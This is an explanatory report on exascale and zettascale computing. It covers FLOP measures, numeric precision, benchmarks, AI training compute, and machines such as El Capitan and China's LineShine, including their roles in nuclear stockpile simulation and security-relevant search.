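# Exascale and Zettascale Computing and the Capacity of State and Non-State Actors

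## What exascale and zettascale measure

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. A zettascale computer would perform at least 10^21, a thousand times as many. By convention, both terms refer to arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, the kind that physicists and engineers use in simulations. The first publicly announced exascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed in 2022. The June 2026 edition of TOP500's twice-yearly public ranking of supercomputers, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), lists five exascale machines: three in the United States, one in China and one in Germany. Nobody has built a zettascale machine by the conventional definition, though the chip maker NVIDIA advertises one under a much looser definition.

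States built these machines for science and, in some cases, for nuclear weapons work. Computing speed also affects security because much of attack and defence consists of searching for something, such as the key to an encrypted message, a flaw that lets an intruder into a program, or a molecule with a desired effect on the body. Headline speeds measure several different things, and whether a given search needs a national laboratory or a few rented chips depends partly on which one is meant.

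### Operations, rates and totals

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so one format can hold both the mass of a star and the mass of an electron. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which manufacturers count as two FLOP. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models, uses the same convention.

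FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations a computer performs per second. A teraflop/s is 10^12 of them, a petaflop/s 10^15, an exaflop/s 10^18 and a zettaflop/s 10^21. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about four years to do what an exascale machine does in one second.

FLOP without the "per second" means the total number of operations in a job, however long it takes. Some writers use FLOPS for the rate and others use it as the plural of FLOP, which is why people so often confuse the two. Dividing a total by a rate gives a time. A job of 10^24 operations takes an exascale machine a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, and takes a machine a hundred times slower a little over three years. What an owner can compute therefore depends on how long they can wait as well as on the machine's rate, and an intelligence service with an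 archive of intercepted messages can wait longer than a thief with a stolen login.

### Why one chip has many speeds

A 64-bit number, also called "double precision" or FP64, carries about sixteen decimal digits. A 16-bit number carries about three. A 4-bit number has only sixteen patterns, which in NVIDIA's format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

A 4-bit format, with only sixteen bit patterns, would be useless for a climate model, because simulations advance in many small steps and rounding errors can accumulate from one step to the next. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) write in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that the traditional simulation fields need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning needs only 32 bits and, increasingly, fewer. A neural network adds up thousands of weighted inputs at a time, so small errors tend to cancel out, and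 software can apply a shared scaling factor to each block of low-precision numbers to keep them in range.

Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 64-bit multiplication involves some 2,800 products of single binary digits, while a 4-bit one involves four. Sixteen 4-bit numbers also take up the same space as one 64-bit number when they move between memory and processor. Designers also choose how much of the chip to give to each kind of arithmetic, and their choices have diverged. The table compares the MI300A, the AMD chip in the American supercomputer El Capitan, with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU (graphics processing unit, the highly parallel type of chip on which most AI runs). The figures come from the data sheets of AMD (2025) and NVIDIA, whose June 2026 numbers are preliminary.

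| Arithmetic | AMD MI300A, peak teraflop/s | NVIDIA Rubin, peak teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 122.6 | 33 |
| 16-bit | 980.6 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,961.2 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit | not listed | 35,000 |

Rubin is about nine times as fast as the older AMD chip in 8-bit work but has barely a quarter of its speed in 64-bit work. NVIDIA also lists a higher 64-bit figure, 200 teraflop/s, for matrix multiplication that the chip emulates with its low-precision units. Rubin's 4-bit speed is more than a thousand times its 64-bit speed, and a factor of a thousand separates exascale from zettascale. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that 64-bit speed had already fallen between NVIDIA's two previous generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

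A vendor can advertise a machine as zettascale by quoting its speed in low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs as delivering "2 ZFLOPS". That figure is for "sparse" 4-bit arithmetic, which counts operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Without the skipped operations, the same installation reaches 1.4 zettaflop/s. In 16-bit arithmetic it reaches 160 exaflop/s. At 33 teraflop/s per chip, its 64-bit speed would be about 1.3 exaflop/s, just above the exascale threshold before any losses.

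Even low-precision peak speeds are hard to convert into estimates of completed work. Hopper chips have a peak speed twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but Glenn K. Lockwood's web note *low precision training* reports that the actual gain in AI training varies widely with the method used to keep the 8-bit values in range.

### Peak speed and three benchmarks

All the chip speeds above are theoretical peaks. A peak is the number of processor cores multiplied by the clock ticks per second and the operations each core can finish per tick. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, has 13.79 million cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second, so its stated peak of 2.736 exaflop/s implies 128 operations per core per tick. No real program keeps every core that busy. On the benchmark used for the ranking, TOP500 lists LineShine at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of its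 peak.

That benchmark is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It factors the matrix of coefficients into two triangular matrices, a step called LU factorization, and then solves for the unknowns one at a time. For n equations, this takes about two-thirds of n^3 operations. The score is that count divided by the time taken.

HPL gives a flattering measure of a computer's speed because slow memory hardly affects the score. Solving ten million equations involves a matrix of 10^14 numbers, which takes up 800 terabytes, and nearly 7 × 10^20 operations, which take about eleven minutes at one exaflop/s. Each number is used in several million operations on average, so the processors can fetch a block of numbers once and work on it for a long time. El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL.

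Many scientific programs work differently. In a model of airflow or heat, each point in space interacts only with its neighbours, so nearly all the entries in the matrix are zero. The program reads each nonzero entry and uses it only once or twice. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark imitates such programs. El Capitan achieves 17.41 petaflop/s on HPCG, less than one percent of its HPL score.

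Most of that drop occurs because El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, can calculate much faster than it can read from memory. According to its data sheet, it can read 5.3 terabytes a second, or about 660 billion 64-bit numbers, and perform 122.6 trillion operations a second. It therefore needs 185 operations per number fetched to stay fully busy. Multiplying by a sparse matrix takes only two, so the arithmetic units are idle about 99 percent of the time. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists both scores for ten systems. The HPCG result ranges from roughly 0.6 percent of the HPL result for the American machine Aurora to 3.6 percent for Japan's Fugaku. Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but comes within a tenth of it on HPCG, so the two machines are nearly equal for some simulations.

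HPL-MxP errs in the opposite direction. It solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does the computationally heavy factorization in low precision, then repeatedly refines the rough answer until it is as accurate as HPL requires. The score uses HPL's operation count, as if the machine had done everything in 64 bits. Dongarra and Luszczek, who describe the benchmark's rules, state that the result is not traditional flop/s. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflop/s, which is 9.2 times its HPL result and not far from its chip's eightfold advantage in 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine, which has no dedicated low-precision accelerators, scores only 3.6 times its HPL result. CHIE-4, a cluster of NVIDIA chips owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, scores 24.4 times its HPL result.

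In the note *HPL-MxP*, Lockwood thinks the benchmark is a poor way to compare machines. The test matrices are easier than HPL's, and on a big machine the low-precision phase takes up nearly all the time, so the score mostly measures chip speed at the lowest precision the rules allow. Halving the precision roughly doubles the score for the same answer. When entries using 8-bit arithmetic began to appear in late 2025, the organisers set a minimum of 16 bits. Lockwood's objection is sound if the score is meant to rank machines for physics, but HPL-MxP is a better rough guide than HPL to what a government supercomputer could contribute to AI work.

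El Capitan's highest score is thus about 960 times its lowest, though all three are valid measurements of the same hardware. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives the same HPL and HPCG figures for the November list. The date of the first exascale machine also depends on the benchmark. Fugaku passed 10^18 operations a second on HPL-MxP in 2020, two years before Frontier, with an HPL score of little more than 0.4 exaflop/s.

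### Coupled and independent work

Speed also depends on how often the parts of a computation must exchange data. In a simulation of the atmosphere, each processor computes one block of air, and after every time step it needs the new values at the edges of the neighbouring blocks. If one message arrives late, all the processors have to wait. This kind of tightly coupled work needs a single machine with a fast internal network.

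Distance alone rules out the alternative, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, and an exascale machine could do 5 × 10^15 operations in that time. Link capacity is also a constraint. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin GPU exchanges data at 3 terabytes a second with the other chips in its rack and at 0.45 terabytes a second with the network outside the rack. A home connection of 100 megabits a second is 240,000 times slower than the link within the rack.

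Independent work has no such needs. To test a billion keys, a coordinator can give each of a thousand computers a million keys and wait for one to report a match. The computers can be in different countries and can drop out at any time. For this kind of work, ten thousand ordinary machines do as well as one large machine with the same total speed, and cost much less to connect.

AI involves both tightly coupled and independent work. Training a large model is tightly coupled because the chips must keep combining their corrections to one shared set of weights (the values that training adjusts). Running the trained model on many unrelated questions is independent work, as long as each site has enough memory to hold a copy.

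### Search as a computing problem

A security-relevant search means trying or generating many candidates to find one that matters for attack or defence. Three quantities fix its size: the number of candidates N, the cost of testing one of them c, and the factor s by which cleverness shrinks the list. The total is then

work = N × c / s

and dividing it by the speed a machine really sustains gives the time.

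Encryption keys show how quickly a problem can outgrow gains in computing speed. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the thousandfold increase in speed from exascale to zettascale lets a machine search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even if testing each value took only one operation instead of many, a zettascale machine would need about eleven billion years to test them all.

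For molecules, c can dominate. A crude score for how well a molecule fits a protein takes little computation, but a detailed simulation of the same pair may take millions of times as much, and a laboratory still has to check the best candidate. For software flaws, s matters a great deal, because someone who understands a program knows which parts to ignore. Once somebody publishes a better method, everyone can use it at almost no cost, which is not true of hardware.

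FLOP/s is only a rough guide to performance on some of these searches. Testing a key involves shuffling and combining bits, with no floating-point arithmetic, and a chip designed for that task can outperform a supercomputer that costs far more.

### A worked example: training GPT-6 Astra

The largest computation in Epoch AI's database is the training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the training took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. With no time lost, that many operations would take about 30 years at one exaflop/s and about 11 days at one zettaflop/s.

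Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and for messages from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical use in large runs at 30 to 50 percent of peak. At that rate, the 11 days become 22 to 36, and the 30 years become 60 to 100. Many of Epoch's compute estimates also rely on an assumed rate of use. When a developer does not publish a total, Epoch may multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and this rate. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, Epoch multiplied 2,500 chip-days by 125 teraflop/s and 30 percent use. The result was 8.1 × 10^21 operations, and GPT-6 Astra took over 100,000 times as many.

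Such figures are rough estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch gives each of its estimates an error margin of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Even the narrowest margin would put GPT-6 Astra's training compute anywhere from 3 × 10^26 to nearly 3 × 10^27 operations, or between 4 and 33 days at one zettaflop/s.

Numerical precision is a larger source of confusion. Epoch counts every operation as one, whatever the length of the numbers, while "exascale" by convention refers to 64-bit operations, which AI developers do not use for training. When Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) appeared, 16-bit training was the norm, 8-bit training was emerging, and it was unclear whether 4-bit training would be stable enough. The figures for NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU installation show how much precision affects measured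 performance. Those in the last column assume 40 percent utilization.

| Arithmetic | Peak speed | GPT-6 Astra at full use | At 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.3 exaflop/s | 23 years | 56 years |
| 16-bit | 160 exaflop/s | 68 days | 170 days |
| 8-bit | 700 exaflop/s | 16 days | 39 days |
| 4-bit | 1,400 exaflop/s | 8 days | 19 days |

El Capitan would need 16 years for the training run judging by its HPL score, but under two judging by its HPL-MxP score. The second estimate is more accurate, though two years is probably optimistic because a benchmark is a much simpler task than a training run.

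OpenAI needed many low-precision chips on a fast network, not a zettascale computer in the strict sense. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each of 100,000 chips sustained one petaflop/s, the run would take about 109 days. Our World in Data estimates that training computation for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, it rises a thousandfold in less than five years.

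### Who has the computing

Four kinds of actor can apply substantial computing power to a search. States run laboratories with machines like El Capitan, which are strong in 64-bit arithmetic and suit tightly coupled work. Large companies, chiefly cloud providers and AI developers, own huge numbers of low-precision chips, also connected by fast networks. Distributed networks consist of volunteers who lend their spare computers to a project, or of cryptocurrency miners. Their combined speed can be enormous, but it is usable only for work that splits into independent parts, and the specialised chips of Bitcoin miners can do only one kind of calculation. Small groups, from university teams to criminal gangs, own very little hardware and rent computing time by the hour or steal it through hijacked cloud accounts and infected machines.

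## El Capitan and the public exascale machines

Five machines in the November 2026 TOP500 exceed one exaflop/s on HPL. The speeds and power figures below come from TOP500's June *Highlights* (2026). They still hold because TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten systems had not changed.

| System | Site | Country | HPL speed, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
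| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | Shared national computing centre |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | Nuclear weapons simulation |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | Open science |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | Open science |
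| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | Open science and industrial research |

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the fewest in its history. The largest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered twelfth at 0.343 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026), a Russian trade report. The report puts the combined speed of all 500 systems at 19.57 exaflop/s, with 38 percent coming from the five exascale machines. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones. China ranks seventh by number of entries, although it has the fastest machine.

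### Why some large machines are missing

Those counts include only computers whose owners have run HPL and submitted the score to the list. In 2022, the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* reported that China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark, said the list had received no results for two of them.

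AI companies account for a larger gap. Lockwood (2025) writes in *SC'25 recap*, his account of that year's main supercomputing conference, that AI firms and hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) "really never started submitting". Microsoft is a partial exception, with its cloud machine Eagle in seventh place. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, looks at xAI's Colossus cluster when it had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 60 teraflop/s each in 64-bit arithmetic, the chips had a combined peak of 6 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's, yet Colossus is not in the top ten.

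Companies rarely give their reasons. The post suggests that a ranking may not be a priority for them, or a cluster's network or reliability may be too poor for a good score. HPL is a hard test of reliability because every part of a huge machine has to keep working for hours. JUPITER's qualifying run lasted two hours and seven minutes and, if the list's data are right, used all 5,884 of the machine's nodes (units with their own processors and memory). Lockwood considers this unlikely to happen again in ordinary use.

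An HPL score would also understate the capability of a new AI cluster, because its chips devote so little of their circuitry to 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's emulated 64-bit mode would not raise the score. Lockwood reports that the rules forbid the leading emulation method, even though it can produce an equally accurate answer much faster. A company that submitted a score would therefore take its whole cluster out of service to get a poor measure of what its customers buy.

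A related cause of the shortage of new entries is that government laboratories buy from the same chip makers as AI companies. Lockwood describes the laboratories as "second in line" for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also links the November low to AI data centres absorbing new hardware.

### The design and ownership of El Capitan

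El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*, it is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California and also serves the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with AMD chips. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gives the cost as $600 million.

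LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 MI300A chips for El Capitan, four to a node. Each chip combines a conventional processor, a GPU and 128 gigabytes of fast memory in one package, so the two processors can share data without copying it between them. The official peak of 2.79 exaflop/s is about 63 teraflop/s per chip. That is about half the 122.6 teraflop/s on AMD's data sheet, because the official figure leaves out the extra speed of the matrix-multiplication circuits.

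The machine has about 6.1 petabytes of memory. A long simulation has to save its state regularly, or one broken part could destroy weeks of work. LLNL (2025) describes a main file store that handles 2.6 terabytes a second and a faster layer near the compute nodes that handles at least 24. Copying the entire memory would take about 39 minutes to the main store and about four to the faster layer. The same slides list the machine's power as 29.6 megawatts during HPL and 34.8 at peak. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running it at 30 megawatts would cost about $26 million a year.

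HPE started delivering El Capitan's compute nodes in March 2024, and the laboratory accepted the system that October, according to *El Capitan System Readiness*. The first users reached it over an unclassified network. In slides for its users, LLNL (2025) scheduled a move into the laboratory's secure computing facility from 17 March 2025, with full production in September.

Researchers outside the weapons programme use Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design that Livermore keeps for unclassified work. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) reports that some classified work will run on Lynx, a much smaller cluster, rather than on El Capitan.

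### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and began its Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995. Laboratories could previously check whether a weapon worked by detonating one. Under the program, they judge this from simulations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. The weapons also change over time, because their materials age and some replacement parts differ from the originals. The fullest public account of the computing involved is the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), by an expert committee that took evidence from all three nuclear weapons laboratories.

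The simulations combine models of burning explosives, materials at extreme pressures and temperatures, the flow of matter, and the movement of neutrons and radiation through it. Neutrons and radiation are usually among the parts that need the most computation. A simulation of flow tracks a few quantities at each point in three-dimensional space. For neutrons, the program must also track direction, which adds two dimensions, and energy, which adds a sixth. With a hundred values in each dimension, going from three dimensions to six raises the number of combinations to update at every time step from a million to a trillion.

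Small steps also require 64-bit arithmetic. If a quantity changes by one part in ten thousand during a step, a 16-bit result rounds back to the old value, and that part of the simulation stays the same no matter how many steps follow. A 64-bit number can register changes of about one part in 10^15. The committee explains that errors matter more here than in most engineering because a nuclear explosion amplifies energy so strongly that a small early disturbance can greatly alter the outcome.

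It is less clear whether AI chips could do this work. The National Academies committee saw "considerable uncertainty" about using processors with lower precision and limited fast memory for the NNSA's programs. Lockwood is more optimistic about Blackwell, because its faster memory eases the usual bottleneck and the chip keeps a useful amount of 64-bit speed. The weapons laboratories evidently expect to make such chips work, since Los Alamos chose the next generation, Rubin, for a classified machine called Mission. It announced Mission in October 2025 and planned to have it running in late 2027.

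The network is harder to do without because the work is tightly coupled. Neutrons and radiation cross between regions of the simulation, and some steps require adding up values from the whole machine, so a laboratory could not usefully spread one such simulation over rented computers in several cities.

Most weapons simulations need far less computing power than El Capitan provides. Routine two-dimensional ones take between an hour and a week on a few nodes of an ordinary cluster. The laboratories call the rare giant ones "hero" calculations. One at Los Alamos ran for six months on 2,400 nodes of an earlier machine, Trinity, and one at Livermore took 5.8 days on three quarters of Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor. El Capitan's peak speed is more than 22 times Sierra's, according to *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) in Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*. If speed rose in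 proportion, the Livermore calculation would take about five hours on the full machine, although programs limited by memory speed gain less. The committee expected the most detailed simulations that specialists want to take months or even years on an exascale machine and to need 5 to 10 petabytes of memory, and El Capitan has enough memory for only the smallest of these.

### Uncertainty and the value of old tests

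A single simulation gives one answer for one set of inputs, and the laboratories know many of the inputs only approximately. They therefore repeat the calculation with different values. For each stage of a weapon's operation they estimate the margin, meaning how far the expected performance lies above the minimum needed, and divide it by the uncertainty in that estimate:

confidence factor = margin / uncertainty

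In an invented example, a margin of 20 with an uncertainty of 5 gives a factor of 4. If a part made by a new process raises the uncertainty to 15, the factor falls to 1.3, even though the expected performance is unchanged. More computing can restore confidence only if it narrows the uncertainty.

Testing every combination of ten uncertain inputs with three possible values each would take 59,049 simulations. At five hours each, they would occupy El Capitan for 34 years. Because both N and c are large in the formula work = N × c / s, the laboratories have to raise s by sampling the combinations and using simplified models for most of them.

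These repeated simulations are independent of one another, so several ordinary clusters could share them. The committee acknowledged this argument against buying one enormous machine. It replied that nobody knows exactly where the models stop being accurate, and that exploring those limits takes both exascale computing and new experiments. That is a reasonable case for having some very large machines, but it does not show how many of the simulations need one.

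Some processes happen on scales too small for any computer to resolve, so the programs replace them with approximate formulas and adjust these until the results match measurements from past test explosions. This works well within the range of those tests, but the committee warned that the methods are not predictive outside it, and that a change in design, manufacturing or even a weapon's age may make them invalid. A faster computer can apply the formulas at finer resolution, but it cannot replace measurements from tests that were never carried out.

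The laboratories still collect some new data at a site in Nevada, from "subcritical" experiments that use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Instruments capture only part of what happens, and scientists work out the rest with detailed simulations. Computing and experiment depend on each other so closely that the committee thought the experimental facilities would be almost useless without computers.

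### How much capacity the machine adds

In training slides, LLNL (2025) argues that better physics, larger sets of repeated simulations and finer three-dimensional detail together require exascale computing. But a state can build nuclear weapons with almost no computing power. The Manhattan Project relied on people with desk calculators and on punched-card machines. Later designers used simplified calculations in one or two dimensions, then tested the weapons. Every weapon design in today's American stockpile dates from that era or derives from it. A lack of nuclear material and engineering would hold back a government seeking its first weapon long before a lack of computing speed did.

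Exascale computing matters more to a state that already has nuclear weapons and wants to change them without testing, but it is not strictly necessary even then. After France stopped testing in 1996, its weapons agency certified a new warhead using data from its last tests and simulations run on computers thousands of times slower than El Capitan. The new warhead was close to a design that France had already tested, so the calculations stayed within the range of the test data.

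The committee's case for more speed rests on three situations further from that range: a new design with little or no test history, a foreign weapon that differs fundamentally from American ones and for which the United States has no test data, and a warhead's flight back through the atmosphere. Sandia estimated that simulating one millisecond of airflow in the most detail would take about three days on a 50-exaflop/s machine. El Capitan would need nearly eight weeks at its peak speed, which no program reaches.

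These estimates come from the laboratories that would receive the machines, and outsiders cannot check them against classified programs. The committee also reported in 2023, when Sierra was still Livermore's largest machine, that all recent assessments had given existing weapons high confidence factors. El Capitan therefore mainly adds the ability to evaluate future changes in more detail and get answers sooner. That is valuable to a nuclear power, but it does not mean that the deterrent depends on exascale computing.

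The hardware is also less exclusive than the rest of the programme. JUPITER has more than half of El Capitan's HPL speed, but Germany has no weapons simulation software to run on it and no test data to calibrate such software. Even nuclear powers have very unequal test records. The United States officially counts 1,054 tests, while China carried out 45. China may therefore have more reason than the United States to want fast computers for this work, but less data to check the results.

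A better method can sometimes remove the need for an exascale machine. The 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, went to a tsunami warning system for the Pacific coast of North America. According to Lockwood, the winners started with a problem that would have taken ten years at a sustained exaflop/s. They split most of the work into 621 independent calculations, each of which took 512 GPUs about an hour. Several computing centres could have shared the 318,000 GPU-hours. With those calculations done, a modest cluster can turn sensor readings into a forecast in less than 0.2 seconds. The method relied on equations in which effects add up, so the team could calculate them separately in advance. Explosions do not behave that way, so weapons scientists cannot expect a similar shortcut.

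### Getting time on Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER

Outside users must apply for time on Frontier and Aurora; they cannot buy it as they would on a commercial cloud. About 60 percent of the time goes to INCITE, a yearly competition open to universities, companies and government bodies, including those outside the United States. Scientists review each project's merit, and computing specialists check whether its software can use so large a machine. The Department of Energy distributes another share through a second competition that favours its own priorities, and the laboratory directors reserve the rest for trial projects and urgent needs.

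Researchers who publish their results pay nothing, while companies that want to keep theirs secret pay the cost of the computing. A grant also provides far less than unrestricted use of the machine. A million node-hours on Frontier equals about four and a half days of the whole system, or roughly 5 × 10^23 operations at its HPL speed.

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, shares time on JUPITER with German funders, who also shared the cost. EuroHPC regularly invites applications from European researchers, companies and public bodies, with a special category for projects that need a very large part of a machine. German researchers can also apply through their national supercomputing association.

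All these routes require a named team to explain its purpose months in advance. They can let a small university group do defensive research on an open machine it could never afford to buy. A criminal group would have to deceive the reviewers and then run its program on a system whose staff monitor its use. Stolen cloud accounts are a far easier source of computing for any job that splits into independent parts.

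### The next public machines

The American successors come from two kinds of deal. Oak Ridge is buying Discovery, Frontier's successor, through a conventional government purchase that became public in 2023, with delivery planned for 2028. Helios, Argonne's successor to Aurora, was still in planning at the end of 2025, and Lockwood also gives 2028 for its delivery.

The other projects involve commercial partners. Oak Ridge announced Lux, a smaller AI machine that draws on Oracle's cloud business, to give researchers earlier access to new AMD chips. Argonne announced two machines with Oracle and NVIDIA: Equinox, similar in size to Lux, and then Solstice, with 100,000 GPUs. Solstice would have more than twice as many chips as El Capitan, though its chips are designed mainly for low-precision work.

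Europe's second exascale project is Alice Recoque, near Paris. EuroHPC signed the contract in November 2025 with the French supplier Eviden, which is using AMD chips. EuroHPC also wants "AI gigafactories" with 100,000 advanced processors each. Its head of infrastructure told the 2025 conference that these would need private money too. None of the American or European successors had reached the top ten by November 2026.

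The terms of these partnerships were still vague when Lockwood wrote. The Department of Energy had identified land beside its laboratories for AI data centres, including a site at Argonne that could supply up to a gigawatt of power, more than thirty times what El Capitan consumes. Lockwood, who previously worked on such partnerships at Microsoft, speculates that cloud companies will build commercial data centres there and give the laboratories part of the computing in return. If so, the government would be both landlord and customer to the cloud companies, and its access to the largest machines would depend on a contract instead of ownership.

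## LineShine, China's exascale machine built on domestic processors

The American laboratories buy their processors from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. The US has restricted such purchases by the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen since 2021. The centre and its partners used a Chinese-designed processor, the LX2, in LineShine. Hardware development started in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), and the machine entered the TOP500 in first place three years later.

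### How the LX2 does a GPU's work

Most large supercomputers use central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers, to direct the work and GPUs to do most of the arithmetic. LineShine has no GPUs. Each of its LX2 processors has 304 CPU cores on two pieces of silicon, and TOP500's count of 13,789,440 cores implies 45,360 processors. Each of the 22,680 nodes has two processors and 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth on a proprietary network called LingQi.

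Each core does its heavy arithmetic in a vector unit, which applies one operation to a row of numbers, and a matrix unit, which multiplies small blocks of numbers. According to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a plasma simulation paper that used a pilot system with LX2 chips, the matrix unit works on eight-by-eight blocks. Each step takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. LineShine's official peak is based on the same number of operations per core per clock tick, so it assumes that the matrix units are always busy.

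Many simulation programs do not consist of matrix multiplications. *Matrix-PIC* puts the vector units at about a quarter of the matrix units' 64-bit speed, so LineShine's peak for such programs would be roughly 0.7 exaflop/s instead of 2.7. El Capitan's official peak of 2.79 exaflop/s leaves out its matrix circuits. A program that uses only vector arithmetic, and whose speed depends on that arithmetic, would probably run faster on El Capitan despite LineShine's higher rank.

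LineShine's software is meant to close this gap by rewriting other calculations as matrix multiplications. Dongarra reports speedups of up to 4.1 times for "stencil" programs, in which each point of a grid takes its new value from its neighbours.

### What the design gains and gives up

The benchmark and power figures in this table come from TOP500. LineShine's memory figures come from Dongarra, and El Capitan's come from Livermore.

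| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, exaflop/s | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPCG, petaflop/s | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Power, megawatts | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| HPL gigaflop/s per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 |
| Fast memory in the chip package, petabytes | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Slower memory, petabytes | 11.5 | none |

A CPU-only machine like LineShine is easier to program than a conventional GPU system, where programmers have to write separate code for the GPU and manage the copying of data to and from it. This is a clear advantage over Frontier and Aurora, but a smaller one over El Capitan, whose CPUs and GPUs already share memory.

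LineShine beats El Capitan by 26 percent on HPCG, the benchmark that imitates simulations limited by memory speed, even though its total memory bandwidth is lower. Each LX2 reads about 4 terabytes a second, so the whole machine reads about 180 petabytes a second, against about 236 for El Capitan. LineShine's higher score relative to its bandwidth may come from its large caches (small stores of recently used data next to the cores), its network or better tuning. Its HPCG score is 1 percent of its HPL score, about the same share as El Capitan's, so omitting GPUs does not guarantee a high share. Fugaku, the only other CPU-only system in the top ten, reaches 3.6 percent.

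LineShine's fast memory holds only 1.5 petabytes, which is a weakness. Dongarra puts the HPL problem at 37,647,359 equations. Its matrix takes up 11.3 petabytes, so most of it had to sit in the slower memory while a dedicated circuit moved blocks in and out. HPL can still run well this way because it uses each number millions of times. A simulation that reads all its data at every time step would slow down badly once it outgrew the fast memory. Still, LineShine's total memory of 13 petabytes exceeds the 5 to 10 petabytes that the National Academies committee expected the most detailed weapons simulations to need.

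The same figures imply that the HPL run lasted about four and a half hours, more than twice as long as JUPITER's. Keeping 22,680 nodes working together for that long suggests a mature machine.

The design is weakest at low-precision work. The LX2's speed doubles each time the length of the numbers is halved, so 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 64-bit. That limits the possible gain on HPL-MxP to about fourfold, and LineShine already gains 3.6-fold. El Capitan gains 9.2-fold because AMD gave its chip extra circuits for short numbers. At its HPL-MxP speed, LineShine would need nearly four years to train GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU Rubin installation has about six times LineShine's peak 16-bit speed per megawatt.

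LineShine also uses 42 percent more power than El Capitan for 22 percent more HPL speed. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the Top500 and it did it without GPUs* concludes that China got to first place "with scale and electricity rather than efficiency". At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, however, LineShine's electricity would cost about $37 million a year, and matching El Capitan's efficiency would save only about $5 million.

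The applications Dongarra lists are civilian. They include a model of the whole Earth system at one-kilometre resolution, which simulates about a year per day of computing, and a simulation of the airflow around a complete aircraft, which also has military uses. A simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, about 1 percent of those nodes' peak. LineShine's designers evidently want more than a benchmark record, since the machine featured in 14 submissions related to the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes.

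### Who made the processors

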